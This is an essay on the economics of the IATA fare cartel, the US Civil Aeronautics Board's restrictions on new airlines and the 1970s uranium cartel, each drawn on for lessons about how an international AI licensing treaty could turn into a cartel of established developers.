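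When IATA's members introduced economy class on the North Atlantic on April 1, 1958, they standardised the fares, the seating and the menu. According to TIME's *How the Great Sandwich War of 1958 Changed the Way We Eat*, the menu was coffee, tea, mineral water and a few simple, cold, inexpensive sandwiches. Pan American and Trans World Airlines served fillings like egg salad or roast beef between two slices of bread. The Scandinavian airline SAS served five slices of ox tongue with lettuce, asparagus and carrots on one slice of bread. Swissair offered twelve small appetiser sandwiches, a main sandwich and two more for dessert. Pan American complained that its competitors were serving full meals, which the economy rules banned.

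IATA's director general, Sir William Hildred, had to define a sandwich. He ruled that it could be open or closed but had to be "cold . . . simple . . . unadorned . . . inexpensive", with a substantial and visible piece of bread, TIME's *So Much for the Sandwich* reported. He banned smoked salmon, oysters, caviar, lobster, game, asparagus and pâté de foie gras, as well as overgenerous helpings of anything else. A spokesman for one airline said it would keep serving the same food, even if it had to roll up the ham to let some bread show. SAS paid a $20,000 fine, but TIME's later account links this to a sales letter that mocked other airlines' food, so the cartel was policing advertising as well as meals.

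The dispute was typical of IATA's enforcement work. Prabhu reports that most infractions concerned the type of service on a flight and few concerned the fare. Airlines may have mostly charged the agreed fares, but the figures cover only the offences that inspectors found, and a private rebate is much harder to detect than a meal that breaks the rules.

### What wore the cartel down

Charter airlines sold whole planeloads, often to tour groups, and did not belong to IATA. A 1948 IATA resolution barred anyone who chartered a member's aircraft from reselling individual seats below IATA fares, but it could not bind airlines outside the association. By 1972 charters carried up to 28 percent of international traffic, according to GKToday's *International Air Transport Association*, a secondary source. Some IATA members set up subsidiaries outside the association to get a share of the charter business.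 A few scheduled airlines also stayed outside, including Loftleiðir of Iceland, which charged substantially less than IATA's members.

These outsiders, the cartel's main competitors, survived partly because the US Civil Aeronautics Board protected them. Although the Board had approved the cartel, it blocked IATA's attempts to make non-members follow IATA fares, apparently because it saw the non-members as a counterweight to the association.

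In the mid-1970s Knut Hammarskjöld, then IATA's director general, told American aviation leaders that the North Atlantic route was a shambles. *N. Atlantic "A Shambles"*, a note in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, reports that he complained of massive overcapacity, costs that had outrun revenue and rampant malpractice. The Bermuda formula had left capacity largely to the airlines, so they could agree on a fare and then put on more seats than they could sell at that price, and the empty seats gave every airline a reason to discount secretly.

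Laker Airways, a British charter airline, opened Skytrain, a cheap scheduled service between London and New York, in the late 1970s. Its supporters accused IATA members of jointly setting fares below cost to drive it out, which led to antitrust claims under US law. Whether or not they did so, airlines that met regularly to agree on high fares were also well placed to agree on low ones when a newcomer appeared.

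The American government had meanwhile begun to deregulate aviation at home. It ordered IATA to justify its immunity or risk losing it, and held hearings in 1979. That October, IATA reorganised itself into a trade association and a separate tariff-coordination tier, and members could join the trade association alone. IATA kept its immunity, although for some years special rules between the United States and European governments covered North Atlantic passenger fares.

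In the 1990s American officials considered using airline alliances to end the IATA fare conferences. Partners such as United and Lufthansa wanted antitrust immunity so they could set prices and schedules together. FlightGlobal reported that the Department of Transportation was considering granting it only if they left the conferences. An IATA official admitted that other airlines would have little reason to attend if half the competition stayed away.

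Antitrust immunity for the main routes ended in 2007. In July 2006 the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed withdrawing it for conferences on fares between the United States and Europe or Australia (the department's *DOT Proposes Revoking IATA's Antitrust Exemption*, 2006). The final order took effect on June 30, 2007 (Federal Register, *International Air Transport Association Tariff Conference Proceeding*, 2007). GKToday dates the withdrawal to 2006 and treats it as complete, but that was the year of the proposal, which did not cover conferences on other American routes.

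The European Union ended its own exemption in stages, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2006* (2006). The exemption ended at the end of 2006 for flights within the EU, in June 2007 for flights to the United States and Australia, and in October 2007 for flights elsewhere. Business Recorder covered the Commission's announcement confirming the last step. IATA retired its standard reference fares in 2017 and says its role in coordinating fares had become completely redundant.

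Governments still approve joint pricing by some airlines. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Active ATI alliances list 2025* (2025) includes groups with antitrust immunity, such as one built around Delta, Air France and KLM. These groups cover fewer airlines than IATA did and compete with each other. The department also attaches conditions. When it approved the American Airlines and British Airways alliance in 2010, it required the partners to give competitors four pairs of take-off and landing slots at London Heathrow for ten years.

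### Did passengers pay more?

Critics and defenders agreed that some fares would have been lower without the conferences. Stephen Wheatcroft, an aviation economist who defended the system in the 1960s, conceded this, and Prabhu supports the point by noting that non-members flew profitably at well below IATA rates. The gap between non-member and IATA fares probably overstates the cartel's effect, because a charter company that sells a whole aircraft at once has fewer empty seats and lower selling costs than a scheduled airline.

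Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Fares in Europe were higher than in the United States, but a writer in The Spectator (1979) argued that costs were higher too. Landing a Boeing 707 cost about £800 at Manchester and $250 at Dallas Fort Worth, and European airlines paid navigation charges that did not exist within the United States. These comparisons suggest that the conferences raised fares, but they do not show by how much.

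IATA's members sometimes cut fares together. In 1952 they introduced tourist class, with tickets up to 30% cheaper than existing fares, according to KLM's *The Origin of Economy Class*. This counts against the idea that the cartel only held prices up. But a monopolist would also want a cheap class for people who could not otherwise afford to fly, as long as it was basic enough that wealthier passengers kept paying for the better one.

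Wheatcroft argued that the airlines did not behave like a monopoly because they did not jointly control capacity, governments supervised the results, and the unanimity rule let any airline that wanted low fares veto an increase. He thought majority voting would have produced higher fares. But the unanimity rule also let an airline with high costs veto a cut. If a vote failed, the old fares usually stayed in place, so the rule mainly protected existing fares. This favoured passengers when costs were rising, but it favoured airlines when larger and faster aircraft were lowering the cost per seat.

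Government supervision was weaker than it looked, because no government could change a fare alone. Airlines from more than a dozen countries flew the North Atlantic, so a New York–London fare set by Britain and the United States would also have bound Alitalia, Lufthansa and Air India, whose governments had no say. In 1963 the Civil Aeronautics Board refused to approve fares that a conference had agreed at Chandler, Arizona. Several foreign countries threatened to suspend U.S. airlines' flights, and the State Department listed those countries for Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rates, Fares, and Practices in Foreign Air Transportation* (1964). The parties soon settled, ending the open-rate period.

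### The case its members made

The airlines' best argument for the fare conferences was interlining, which lets a passenger travel on two or more airlines with a single ticket. IATA (2002) said that passengers could pay in one currency and change route or airline at short notice, and that jointly agreed flexible fares were a key part of this system. Airlines did need some form of agreement, because when one sells a ticket that includes another's flight, the two must settle how much the second will receive.

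That agreement does not require every airline on a route to agree on every passenger's fare. The American government found in 2006 that airlines could set interline fares without the conferences, and that alliances had made connecting journeys easier. A European Commission question-and-answer sheet, *Verbod kartelvorming*, reported that more than 97% of air journeys within Europe either involved no interlining or used a system that did not depend on IATA's conferences. These findings date from after the growth of alliances, so they are weak evidence about 1950, when airlines had fewer alternatives. The Commission also accepted that the benefits should be greater on routes outside Europe, where more passengers changed planes and air treaties often restricted other forms of cooperation. Interlining may have justified the conferences at first, but they kept their immunity after it was no longer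 needed.

IATA also claimed to protect stable service. Many people then saw air transport as a public service that needed special protection, as Tate recalled in a later note to *The Associative Principle* (1975). But the conferences did not prevent the overcapacity and losses of the 1970s, and fixed fares probably made them worse by stopping airlines from openly cutting prices to fill seats. The open-rate periods passed without a price war, but airlines were still following the old fares, so those periods don't show what competition would have done.

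The system's defenders said it protected small national airlines, and this is the claim it most clearly fulfilled. Every airline had a veto, and Prabhu notes that a government would probably reject any fare that left its own airline without a profit. Passengers on all the other airlines paid for this protection, including those from countries with no interest in the protected airline. A government that wanted a national airline could have subsidised it directly, at a visible cost to its own taxpayers. Some economists at a 1966 shipping seminar in Geneva argued that government officials in IATA negotiations often pressed their airline's interests instead of their country's, which is close to what Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

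A critic in The Spectator (1964) called safety aviation's universal excuse for high charges, lateness and poor service. He recalled that when Lord Brabazon, a British aviation pioneer, campaigned for jet aircraft to burn paraffin instead of petrol, many people thought he was on the side of safety and IATA's technical representatives were not. This is one hostile columnist's account, but it describes a problem that an AI safety body could also have. Outsiders find it hard to tell a real safety argument from a commercial one when the same companies make both.

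### What an AI treaty body would share with IATA

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would resemble ICAO much more than IATA, since it would have no reason to discuss prices. But aviation had ICAO and still ended up with a price cartel, because the governments at Chicago settled technical rules and left economic ones to bilateral deals and the airlines' association. The AI proposals leave a similar gap in economic rules.

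AI developers would have no equivalent of interlining to justify talking about prices. A customer can use two companies' models together without the companies agreeing on anything. Developers might need common test methods, or a way to warn each other of dangerous faults, but they could have both without knowing each other's prices. AI models are also harder to standardise than a seat on a given route, so a price agreement would have to cover speed, usage limits and quality, and developers could argue over each of these as the airlines argued over sandwiches.

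A safety agreement could expand in a similar way. If it limited the computing power used for training, developers would put more effort into better training methods, or into giving a model more computing power to answer each question. The treaty body might then have good safety reasons to regulate those too, whereas IATA had no such reasons for regulating in-flight food. But every extension would give the licensed developers another part of their business to negotiate with each other.

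Charter airlines limited what the IATA cartel could charge because governments let them fly and the American regulator protected them. Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent in AI. A licensing treaty that banned some of them for safety reasons would remove the kind of competitor that the fare conferences never managed to get rid of.

The European Commission's last exemption contained some of the safeguards that such a body would need. The Commission required fare talks to be open to any airline that flew the route or intended to. It left each airline free to set its own fares afterwards, and barred discussion of how many seats to sell at each fare. It got at least ten days' notice of every meeting, could send observers, and received a full report within six weeks. An AI treaty could copy the rules on openness, observers and reporting almost unchanged. But its safety rules would have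 to be binding, and its members would have to discuss capacity if the treaty aimed, like the 2026 proposal for AI laboratories to slow down together, to limit how much developers train or release.

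## The US Civil Aeronautics Board: forty years without a new trunk airline

Although the Civil Aeronautics Board protected IATA's competitors on international routes, on domestic routes it protected established airlines from newcomers. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed a federal certificate to run a regular passenger service between states. The largest certificate holders, known as trunk airlines, flew the main routes between big cities. FindLaw, a legal information site, counts 16 original trunk airlines. By 1978, ten of them remained, with 90 percent of the market, and no new trunk airline had joined them.

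Congress wrote a standard that any airline could in theory meet, with no limit on the number of trunk airlines, but in practice the standard capped the number at 16. An AI licence could have the same effect, so it matters which parts of the closure came from the law and which came from the officials who applied it.

### The test in the 1938 Act

The U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) barred a new airline from a route unless the regulator found that the airline was "fit, willing, and able" to run the service properly and that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service. An airline that was already flying needed to prove only that it had flown its routes continuously from May 14, 1938 until the certificate rules took effect. It then got its certificate unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient.

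A new airline could show that it was fit by hiring good pilots and raising enough money, but whether its service was necessary depended on what other airlines did. The Act barred the regulator from limiting how many flights an airline ran on routes it already held, so established airlines could answer most claims of unmet demand by offering to add flights. The Act also required the regulator to value competition only "to the extent necessary" to develop an air system suited to commerce, the mail and national defence.

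The airlines had asked for this law, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Their spokesman urged Congress to pass it in the 1938 session if it wanted to keep an air industry.

### How newcomers lost

The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, a 1970s think tank paper, reports that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often to serve new routes at lower fares, and that the Board had granted none. The paper does not separate applications the Board refused after a hearing from those it never decided, and some applicants may have been unfit to fly. It also counts 86 smaller airlines that had entered since 1938, but none could run a regular service on the major interstate routes.

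North American Airlines, a group of low-fare carriers that the Board allowed to fly only irregularly, failed to meet the burden of proof. In April 1953 the group applied for new routes, including one from San Francisco to New York through Los Angeles, Denver and Chicago. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *North Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (D.C. Circuit, 1957), the Board divided the application among three cases, so the group had to argue for a national service one piece at a time. A year later the group asked to bring the eastern part into the Denver case, and the Board refused because the request was late and would make the case too large.

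After the hearing, the Board refused North American and gave routes to Continental and Western, largely to strengthen those two airlines. The Board's examiner had described the Board's basic problem as increasing competition "while strengthening existing carriers". If a regulator treats the health of existing airlines as part of the public interest, a newcomer's low fares count against its application, because they take customers from those airlines. The Board also cited the group's past violations of the Act, but the court upheld the refusal without relying on them, so a low-fare applicant with a clean record could have lost on the same grounds.

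Established airlines could object to any application, since the Act let "any interested person" file a protest. When fourteen companies applied in early 1946 to carry air freight, the passenger airlines opposed every one. American, Trans World, United and Continental joined the North American appeal. An airline that paid some lawyers' fees to object might avoid losing a profitable route to a newcomer.

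The Act required the regulator to decide applications "as speedily as possible", but cases took years. Trans World asked to add Denver to its routes in 1945, and the preliminary conference took place in 1953. These delays hurt established airlines too, but they had income from other routes. A newcomer had to keep its investors waiting without that income. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a profit that arrives eight years late is worth less than half as much.

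Delay also led to more delay. In March 1967 the Board began investigating nonstop flights in eighteen markets, including Miami to Los Angeles. The record closed in 1973. In 1977, in *Delta Air Lines Inc v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, a court sent the decision back because the parties had not had a chance to contest what had happened since the record closed.

Charter airlines were the most likely new entrants, since they already had aircraft and crews. The Board held that a 1962 law barred it from giving them scheduled routes. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading in *World Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1976), a case that eight established airlines had joined. By then the charter airlines had lost years in which they could have argued for routes.

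In the early 1970s the Board stopped considering new routes. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978 and helped to dismantle it, wrote in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that for almost six years the Board refused, as a matter of policy, to hear any application to change an airline's routes.

### Flights the Board did not control

The Board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state. California had cities large enough and far enough apart to support such airlines, and until 1965 the state regulated them lightly. Economists could therefore compare these airlines' fares with fares on routes the Board regulated.

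Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulation raised domestic fares by as much as 50 to 100 percent. His earlier work, as reported in Reason's *Trends* (1973), compared California routes with routes between north-eastern cities and concluded that 1965 interstate fares would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board. The two estimates are close, since the earlier one implies that the Board raised fares by 47 to 89 percent.

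That comparison covered only a few routes. Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, built a model of what a flight costs and used it to predict what fares would be without regulation on 30 major routes around the country. He tested the model by predicting fares on the California routes. GAO, Congress's audit agency, later found his assumptions and methods generally valid and used them, with some changes, to estimate the effect of regulation from 1969 to 1974.

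Two features of California may have exaggerated the gap. Its three main routes were unusually busy, which made it easier to fill aircraft. Jordan replied that the trunk airlines flew the same routes with emptier aircraft because they matched their schedules to traffic less closely. The California airlines also bought old aircraft cheaply from the trunk airlines, which retired them early. Those aircraft would have cost more if every airline had wanted to keep flying them. Neither seems enough to explain fares a third or more below the Board's.

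California's market had been open, but the state's own regulator had effectively closed the main routes to new airlines by late 1969. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), the largest airline flying only within the state, had never had a union, but some of its staff voted for one in early 1971, and it had its first strike in 1973. Jordan thought closed entry had made this easier, though he called the evidence far from conclusive.

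### Where the money went

The trunk airlines charged high fares, faced little threat from new airlines and saw traffic grow by 12.7 percent a year from 1946 to 1974. Yet Kahn reports that their return on equity averaged only 3 percent in the first half of the 1970s. Sir William Hildred's sandwich rulings had tried to stop airlines from competing away the profit from fixed fares by serving better food. Under the Board, airlines competed it away by adding flights, which the Act did not let the Board limit.

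Suppose three airlines fly a route where the Board has set the fare at $60 and 1,500 people travel each day. The airlines share $90,000 a day in revenue however many flights they run. Each flight has 100 seats and costs $3,000. An airline can raise its revenue only by taking passengers from the other two, which it does by adding flights.

Let *R* be the route's revenue and *n* the number of equal airlines. If an airline's share of passengers equals its share of flights, and each airline chooses the number of flights that earns it the most, their total spending on flights is:

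R × (n − 1)/n

Three airlines therefore spend two-thirds of their revenue on flights and keep the rest. But travellers may try the airline with the most departures first, which would give it more than its proportional share. If passengers divide according to the number of flights raised to a power *a*, total spending becomes:

a × R × (n − 1)/n

With *a* at 1.5, the three airlines spend the whole $90,000 on 30 flights, half the seats are empty, and nobody makes a profit. If the Board then raised the fare to $80 to help them, and no passengers stopped travelling, the airlines would run 40 flights with even more empty seats and still make no profit.

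The trunk airlines' actual figures were not far from this example. In 1973 they filled 52.4 percent of their seats. Jordan's figures also show how much more the airlines outside the Board's control got from their aircraft and staff:

| | Trunk airlines | Airlines flying within one state |
|---|---|---|
| Coach seats filled, 1954–1965 | 59.1% | 71.2% (California) |
| Passenger-miles per employee, 1965 | 333,000 | 804,000 (PSA) |
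| Labour's share of costs, 1973–1974 | 45.7% | 26.1% (Air California), 28.4% (Southwest, in Texas) |

The staffing comparison is somewhat unfair to the trunk airlines, because they carried more cargo and offered first class, while Air California and Southwest were young companies with few long-serving employees. After allowing for differences in service, Jordan still estimated PSA's output per employee at about twice the trunk average.

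Closed entry gave unions more bargaining power. If the trunk airlines agreed to higher wages, no new airline paying lower wages could take their passengers, and the trunk airlines could ask the Board for higher fares to cover the cost. Aircraft makers also gained. Jordan thought some models, such as the DC-7, would probably never have existed without the Board, because they cost more to run and offered only a somewhat better flight.

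Passengers valued the frequent flights and empty adjacent seats, but the Board's fares kept them from choosing a fuller aircraft and a cheaper ticket. Low profits are therefore poor evidence that a closed industry does not harm its customers. Members of a licensing club of AI developers could likewise spend their rents on salaries, chips and data centres and truthfully report thin profits.

### Agreements to fly less

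The Board could not order airlines to run fewer flights, but it could approve agreements among them to do so. Under the 1938 Act, airlines had to file their agreements with each other, including any meant to eliminate "wasteful competition". The regulator had to approve each agreement unless it found the agreement to be against the public interest, and approval removed antitrust liability. In the early 1970s the Board approved agreements under which competing airlines jointly cut their flights.

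In the example above, suppose the three airlines agree to cut their flights from 30 to 21. They now fill 71 percent of their seats, about the same as the California airlines, and spend $63,000 a day, which leaves $27,000 in profit. Passengers still pay $60 and have fewer departures to choose from, although a fare of $42 would cover the cost. If newcomers could fly the route, one of them could offer a fare close to $42, but with entry closed, the airlines keep the whole saving.

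The saving is real, because the original 30 flights wasted fuel and crews' time. One legal study of the period proposed cutting airline capacity much further and linked the cuts to lower emissions. Output restrictions, meaning agreements to produce less than competitors otherwise would, can therefore benefit the public and still be bad for customers. An agreement among AI laboratories to train fewer models would have both effects.

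### The case for the Board

The Board's defenders believed that unrestricted competition would ruin the airlines and leave the country without a dependable network. The government wanted airlines that could carry mail, support national defence and eventually operate without subsidies. The network grew quickly for decades. Even defenders accepted that significant changes were possible and desirable, as Landry did in *Some Plain Talk About Airlines and Regulation*, which also warned against judging the system in the abstract.

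Not all the established airlines believed that reform would mean less regulation. In a 1977 debate in *Regulation*, a magazine then published by the American Enterprise Institute, American Airlines president Albert Casey called the proposed law "re-regulation" because its own drafters expected the Board to need more staff and money. He was right that a reform that keeps the regulator can give it more work.

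Service to small towns was the argument with the most appeal in Congress. In principle, an airline could use profits from busy routes to pay for flights to places with few passengers. But airlines that competed by adding flights on busy routes spent much of that money there, leaving less for small towns.

### What happened after 1978

Pressure for reform built slowly. *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) dates the first proposals for major change to 1951. In *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, Kennedy (1976) recalled that the Senate subcommittee he chaired heard 72 witnesses over ten days of hearings in the mid-1970s. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The Board lost control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984.

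New airlines soon appeared and Southwest began flying outside Texas, but most of the newcomers did not last. People Express, a low-fare airline that began flying in 1981, sold itself to a larger group within six years. Average inflation-adjusted fares fell, but they had also fallen under the Board as jets replaced propeller aircraft, so the decline alone is weak evidence that deregulation lowered fares. Economists who compared actual fares with estimates of what the Board would have allowed generally found that passengers saved money, though travellers on short or thinly served routes often gained less.

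Critics pointed first to the losses that airlines made soon after the Act. Kahn replied that the major airlines had suffered similar losses in 1974 and 1975, when regulation was at its tightest, and that critics could not ignore the profitable years of 1978 and 1979. The complaint about concentration has held up better. Mergers in the 1980s, and again after 2005, left American, Delta, United and Southwest with most domestic passengers, whereas ten trunk airlines dominated the market in 1978. Airlines that control most flights at a large airport have often charged more there.

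These criticisms show that open entry is not enough, though they do not make a good case for the Board, which let its 16 trunk airlines shrink to ten without admitting any replacements. After 1978 an airline no longer had to convince the government that it was necessary, but it still needed gates and, at a few crowded airports, take-off slots, most of which its larger competitors held. Developers entering under an AI treaty that licensed every qualified applicant would face a similar problem if the existing licensees controlled the supply of advanced chips.

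### What better drafting could have fixed

The 1938 Act itself created some of the barriers. It made newcomers prove that they were necessary, excused the existing airlines from doing so, and favoured approval of agreements between competitors. But the entry freeze came from the Board, which refused for years to hear any route cases even though the Act set no quota and required a public hearing on each application.

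The Board could also act quite differently without any change in the law. In January 1978, nine months before the reform, its *Order Regarding California-Nevada Low-Fare Route Proceeding* (1978) dealt with applications for low-fare routes between the two states. Air California, which had grown up outside the Board's control, applied alongside American, United and other trunk airlines. By then the Board had new members who wanted competition.

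Stigler's theory explains why the airlines wanted the 1938 Act, but it has trouble explaining why Congress repealed most of it over the objections of several large airlines. The repeal supports Levine's argument in *Revisionism Revised?* that bad regulation may come from mistakes and is not the inevitable result of politics. An AI treaty might be harder to correct, because Congress could change the airline law by itself, while a treaty's members would all have to agree to a change, including those whose own developers benefited from closed entry.

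A draft bill from the White House (1975) would have required a hearing within 60 days of most applications and let courts review any dismissal. The White House's covering memo, *Airline Regulatory Reform* (1975), says the bill would also eliminate anticompetitive agreements. The 1978 Act changed the test for approving a new service. The service had to be consistent with the public convenience and necessity rather than required by it, and objectors had to prove that it was not consistent.

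An AI treaty could copy the deadline and the right to go to court. It should be more careful about the burden of proof, because a regulator that is unsure whether a model is dangerous should be able to say no. The treaty should therefore separate safety from whether the market needs another developer. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-504* (1978), the deregulation act, did this by making safety the Board's highest priority while opening the routes.

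The 1938 Act already regulated aircraft safety without requiring manufacturers to prove that the country needed another aircraft. Anyone with an interest in a new design could apply for a safety certificate, and the regulator could order whatever tests it thought reasonably necessary. If the aircraft met the standards, the regulator had to issue the certificate.

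## The uranium producers' cartel of the 1970s and the lawsuits that followed

From 1972, uranium mining companies from Canada, France, South Africa and Australia, and the British group Rio Tinto Zinc (RTZ), ran a cartel that set minimum prices and shared out sales. Like the airline agreements, the cartel had governments behind it. Governments had approved the airline agreements openly, in treaties and published orders, but the Canadian government, which helped to organise the cartel, said little about it in public. The trade press reported the cartel's meetings and prices, and some of its internal records came out in 1976, when activists obtained one member's files. American buyers later sued for billions of dollars, and the companies' governments worked to keep the evidence out of American courts.

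### A ban that left mines idle

Mines sell uranium as yellowcake, a concentrated oxide. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that sustains a reactor's chain reaction. Most reactors need about 3 percent, so a plant has to enrich the uranium first. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission owned the enrichment plants that most Western utilities relied on. A 1964 law opened those plants to private customers but excluded foreign uranium meant for American reactors. American utilities could buy and store foreign uranium but could not use it as fuel. A Canadian government paper in the record of *International Uranium Supply and Demand* (House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, 1977) put the American share of the non-communist market at about 70 percent when the ban took effect.

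The Commission also competed with foreign mines by running down its own stockpile. In 1972 it adopted a method called split tails. To make one kilogram of fuel, an enrichment plant needs this much natural uranium:

(p − t) / (0.711 − t)

Here *p* is the percentage of U-235 in the fuel and *t* is the percentage left in the waste, or tails. For 3 percent fuel, the plant needs 5.5 kilograms if it leaves 0.20 percent in the waste and 6.6 kilograms if it leaves 0.30 percent. The Commission planned to run its plants at close to 0.30 but bill customers as if they ran at 0.20. The customer brought 5.5 kilograms, and the other 1.1 came from the American stockpile. About a sixth of the uranium came from government stocks, including uranium for foreign reactors that foreign mines could otherwise have supplied.

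According to Gray's *You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel*, Canada told the State Department in 1970 that its uranium industry was running at a third of capacity while the American industry was almost fully employed. In October 1971 the Commission proposed to keep the ban until the late 1970s. Its plan for selling the stockpile protected only the American market.

### How the producers shared out sales

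The producers first met in Paris in February 1972. Stewart (1981), in *Canada's role in the international uranium cartel*, says the Canadian government started the discussions. He also finds some support for the theory that RTZ was behind them, because RTZ and the French and South African sales agencies may already have had an organisation of their own.

Most of the early quarrels were about market shares. Two groups of newcomers had large deposits but no production yet. Gulf Minerals, the Canadian subsidiary of the American company Gulf Oil, was developing the Rabbit Lake mine in Saskatchewan with Uranerz, a German-owned company, and several Australian companies expected to open mines in the mid-1970s. The president of Denison Mines, an established Canadian producer, wanted Rabbit Lake postponed or its output cut. The Australians wanted the agreement to last until 1980, since quotas that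 expired in 1977 would be of little use to them. Some of them were suspected of selling all they could below the cartel's proposed prices. The established producers could not keep either group out, so they had to offer both part of the market.

Canadian competition law allowed cartels that affected only exports, but in this case only if every Canadian uranium producer joined, which made it harder for any of them to stay out. Gulf was reluctant to join because it already had customers and its parent feared prosecution in the United States. Jack Austin, Canada's deputy energy minister, told Gulf and Uranerz that Canadian companies had to obey Canadian law. In April 1972 an internal Gulf memo predicted that refusing would badly damage its relations with the Canadian government. *The Uranium Club* (2024), a history, argues that the location of Gulf's mines was one of the main influences on its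 part in the cartel.

The government's lawyers still thought the arrangement might be criminal. At a meeting in Johannesburg in May, Austin told the producers that the cabinet could protect them with a regulation if they asked for one. He did not mention that the cabinet had already told him to draft it. Denison, Rio Algom (RTZ's Canadian subsidiary) and the state-owned Eldorado Nuclear agreed to ask. Austin did not need Gulf or Uranerz to agree. In August the energy minister set legally binding export volumes and prices for all the producers, and the Atomic Energy Control Board had orders to block any export below the minimum price.

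The cartel fixed prices and rigged bids. In a rigged bid, the sellers agree in advance who will win, and the others quote higher prices so that the buyer seems to have a choice. George White, who ran the uranium broker Nuexco, told the subcommittee that he would find all his Canadian and Australian suppliers in Paris at the same time. Soon afterwards, utilities would report new foreign quotations that looked surprisingly alike.

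Middlemen threatened this system because they could buy at the minimum price and resell, perhaps for less, to utilities that the cartel had assigned to other producers. Westinghouse, the largest American reactor maker, acted as a middleman by selling utilities long-term uranium supplies along with its reactors. The producers therefore had a reason to offer Westinghouse worse terms than they offered utilities, and Westinghouse later accused them of refusing to supply it at all.

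The cartel was run cheaply. Members funded a secretariat in proportion to their quotas, and Canada's 27 percent share came to about $20,000 a year, which implies a total budget of roughly $75,000. Policing was less effective than IATA's, and Stewart cites a press report that suggestions of cheating nearly started a fist fight.

### How much of the price rise the cartel caused

Yellowcake cost about $6 a pound in early 1973 and $41 in late 1976. The cartel's official prices rose much less. Canada's minimum for immediate delivery was $5.40 in 1972 and $8.20 in 1974. Statistics Canada's *Canada Year Book 1974* (1974) reports that in November 1972 Denison and the state-owned Uranium Canada confirmed a sale of 8.9 million pounds to Spanish utilities for delivery from 1974 to 1977. The utilities were to pay nearly $60 million, or about $6.70 a pound.

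Gray estimates that the world price was below $5 when the cartel formed and that the cartel added about $2 in 1973. That is a rise of roughly 40 percent for buyers outside the United States, although some of it might have happened anyway, since American prices were rising too. The market price passed the cartel's minimums early in 1974, and Canada withdrew them a year later, so they can't directly explain a rise from $8 to $41.

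Several other causes can explain much of it:

- The oil shock of late 1973 made utilities anxious about long-term fuel supplies. American utilities' inquiries for uranium rose from 15,000 tons in 1972 to 150,000 tons in 1973, by Gray's figures.
- The American government began to require long-term enrichment contracts with fixed quantities and dates, so utilities had to secure uranium years ahead.
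- The Atomic Energy Commission proposed to make customers supply the extra uranium that split tails had taken from its stockpile. In the formula above, this raises a customer's needs by 20 percent.
- Australia banned new export contracts in 1973, and France began a very large reactor programme in 1974.

Westinghouse itself was another cause of the price rise. It had promised utilities about 72 million pounds of uranium that it did not own, at around $10 a pound. This was a short sale eight times the size of the Spanish contract. White explained that a short sale satisfies a buyer without taking any uranium off the market, so Westinghouse's promises kept prices low around 1970, when about 15 American mills closed. That left fewer mills to meet the shortage when it came. At $25 a pound, the 1975 price, Westinghouse stood to lose about $1.1 billion, and at $41 about $2.2 billion. Purchases by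 Westinghouse and the customers it let down pushed the price up further. Gulf's chairman, Jerry McAfee, said in Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout* that Westinghouse deserved the same treatment as any commodity speculator who had misjudged the market.

Westinghouse argued that the cartel was the main cause. It claimed that in about March 1973 American producers agreed to stop opposing an end to the import ban, and that foreign producers promised in return not to sell below the American price. White said he knew of no such deal. If it existed, it would explain how a foreign cartel could raise prices in a market that its uranium could not yet enter. American utilities were planning for the late 1970s, when the government would begin to lift the ban, and cheap foreign offers for those years would have limited what American mines could charge.

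White thought the cartel was too slow to matter. By the time its members had gone home, consulted their companies and negotiated with a buyer, the American price had usually risen above theirs. But Nuexco's February 1974 report put the cartel's proposed prices for 1980 delivery 10 to 20 percent above its own current price. Even if nobody had paid those prices yet, American sellers could infer that foreign producers would not undercut them. White had no obvious stake in high prices, since Nuexco usually earned a fixed fee per pound, but he did business with both sides.

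The literature remains divided on how much the cartel contributed to the price rise. *Market Coordination by the Uranium Oxide Industry* (1980) treats the United States and the rest of the non-socialist world as two submarkets, which would limit how far a foreign minimum price could spread. Gray says the cartel was clearly not a significant factor in the price rise. Stewart contrasts this view with Westinghouse's.

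The timing supports Gray on the minimum prices, but quotas could have had a slower effect. A mine that postponed expansion in 1972 because of its quota had less to sell in 1975. White's firm estimated that higher costs alone would have brought the 1976 price to around $30, though he admitted the firm was not proud of the analysis. On that estimate, the cartel, the oil shock, Westinghouse and everything else together account for the remaining $11.

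### The leak and the Chicago lawsuit

In September 1975 Westinghouse told 27 American and three Swedish utilities that it would not deliver the uranium it had promised them. The utilities sued. In 1976 someone took about 200 pages of confidential papers from the files of Mary Kathleen Uranium, an Australian company in the RTZ group. Friends of the Earth Australia, an environmental group, passed copies to Jim Harding, an adviser to a California energy commissioner. Harding and other California officials gave summaries to the press, Congress and the Justice Department, whose investigation of uranium prices had been flagging.

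In October 1976 Westinghouse filed suit in Chicago against 29 American and foreign uranium producers, accusing them of conspiring to fix prices. Under American antitrust law a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Nine foreign defendants refused to appear, and Westinghouse's lawyer told the court that one of them had torn up the complaint in front of the process server. In January 1979 the trial judge entered a default judgment, which held the nine liable because they had not contested the claims.

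Westinghouse then asked the judge to stop the defaulters from moving their American assets abroad. According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1980), within hours of receiving the order RTZ told its subsidiaries' staff to move as much money as they could to Canada, and about $3.2 million left one subsidiary's accounts. The order covered transfers above $10,000, so the subsidiary wrote 481 cheques for slightly less, worth $3.9 million in total. The judge then required court approval for transfers of any size.

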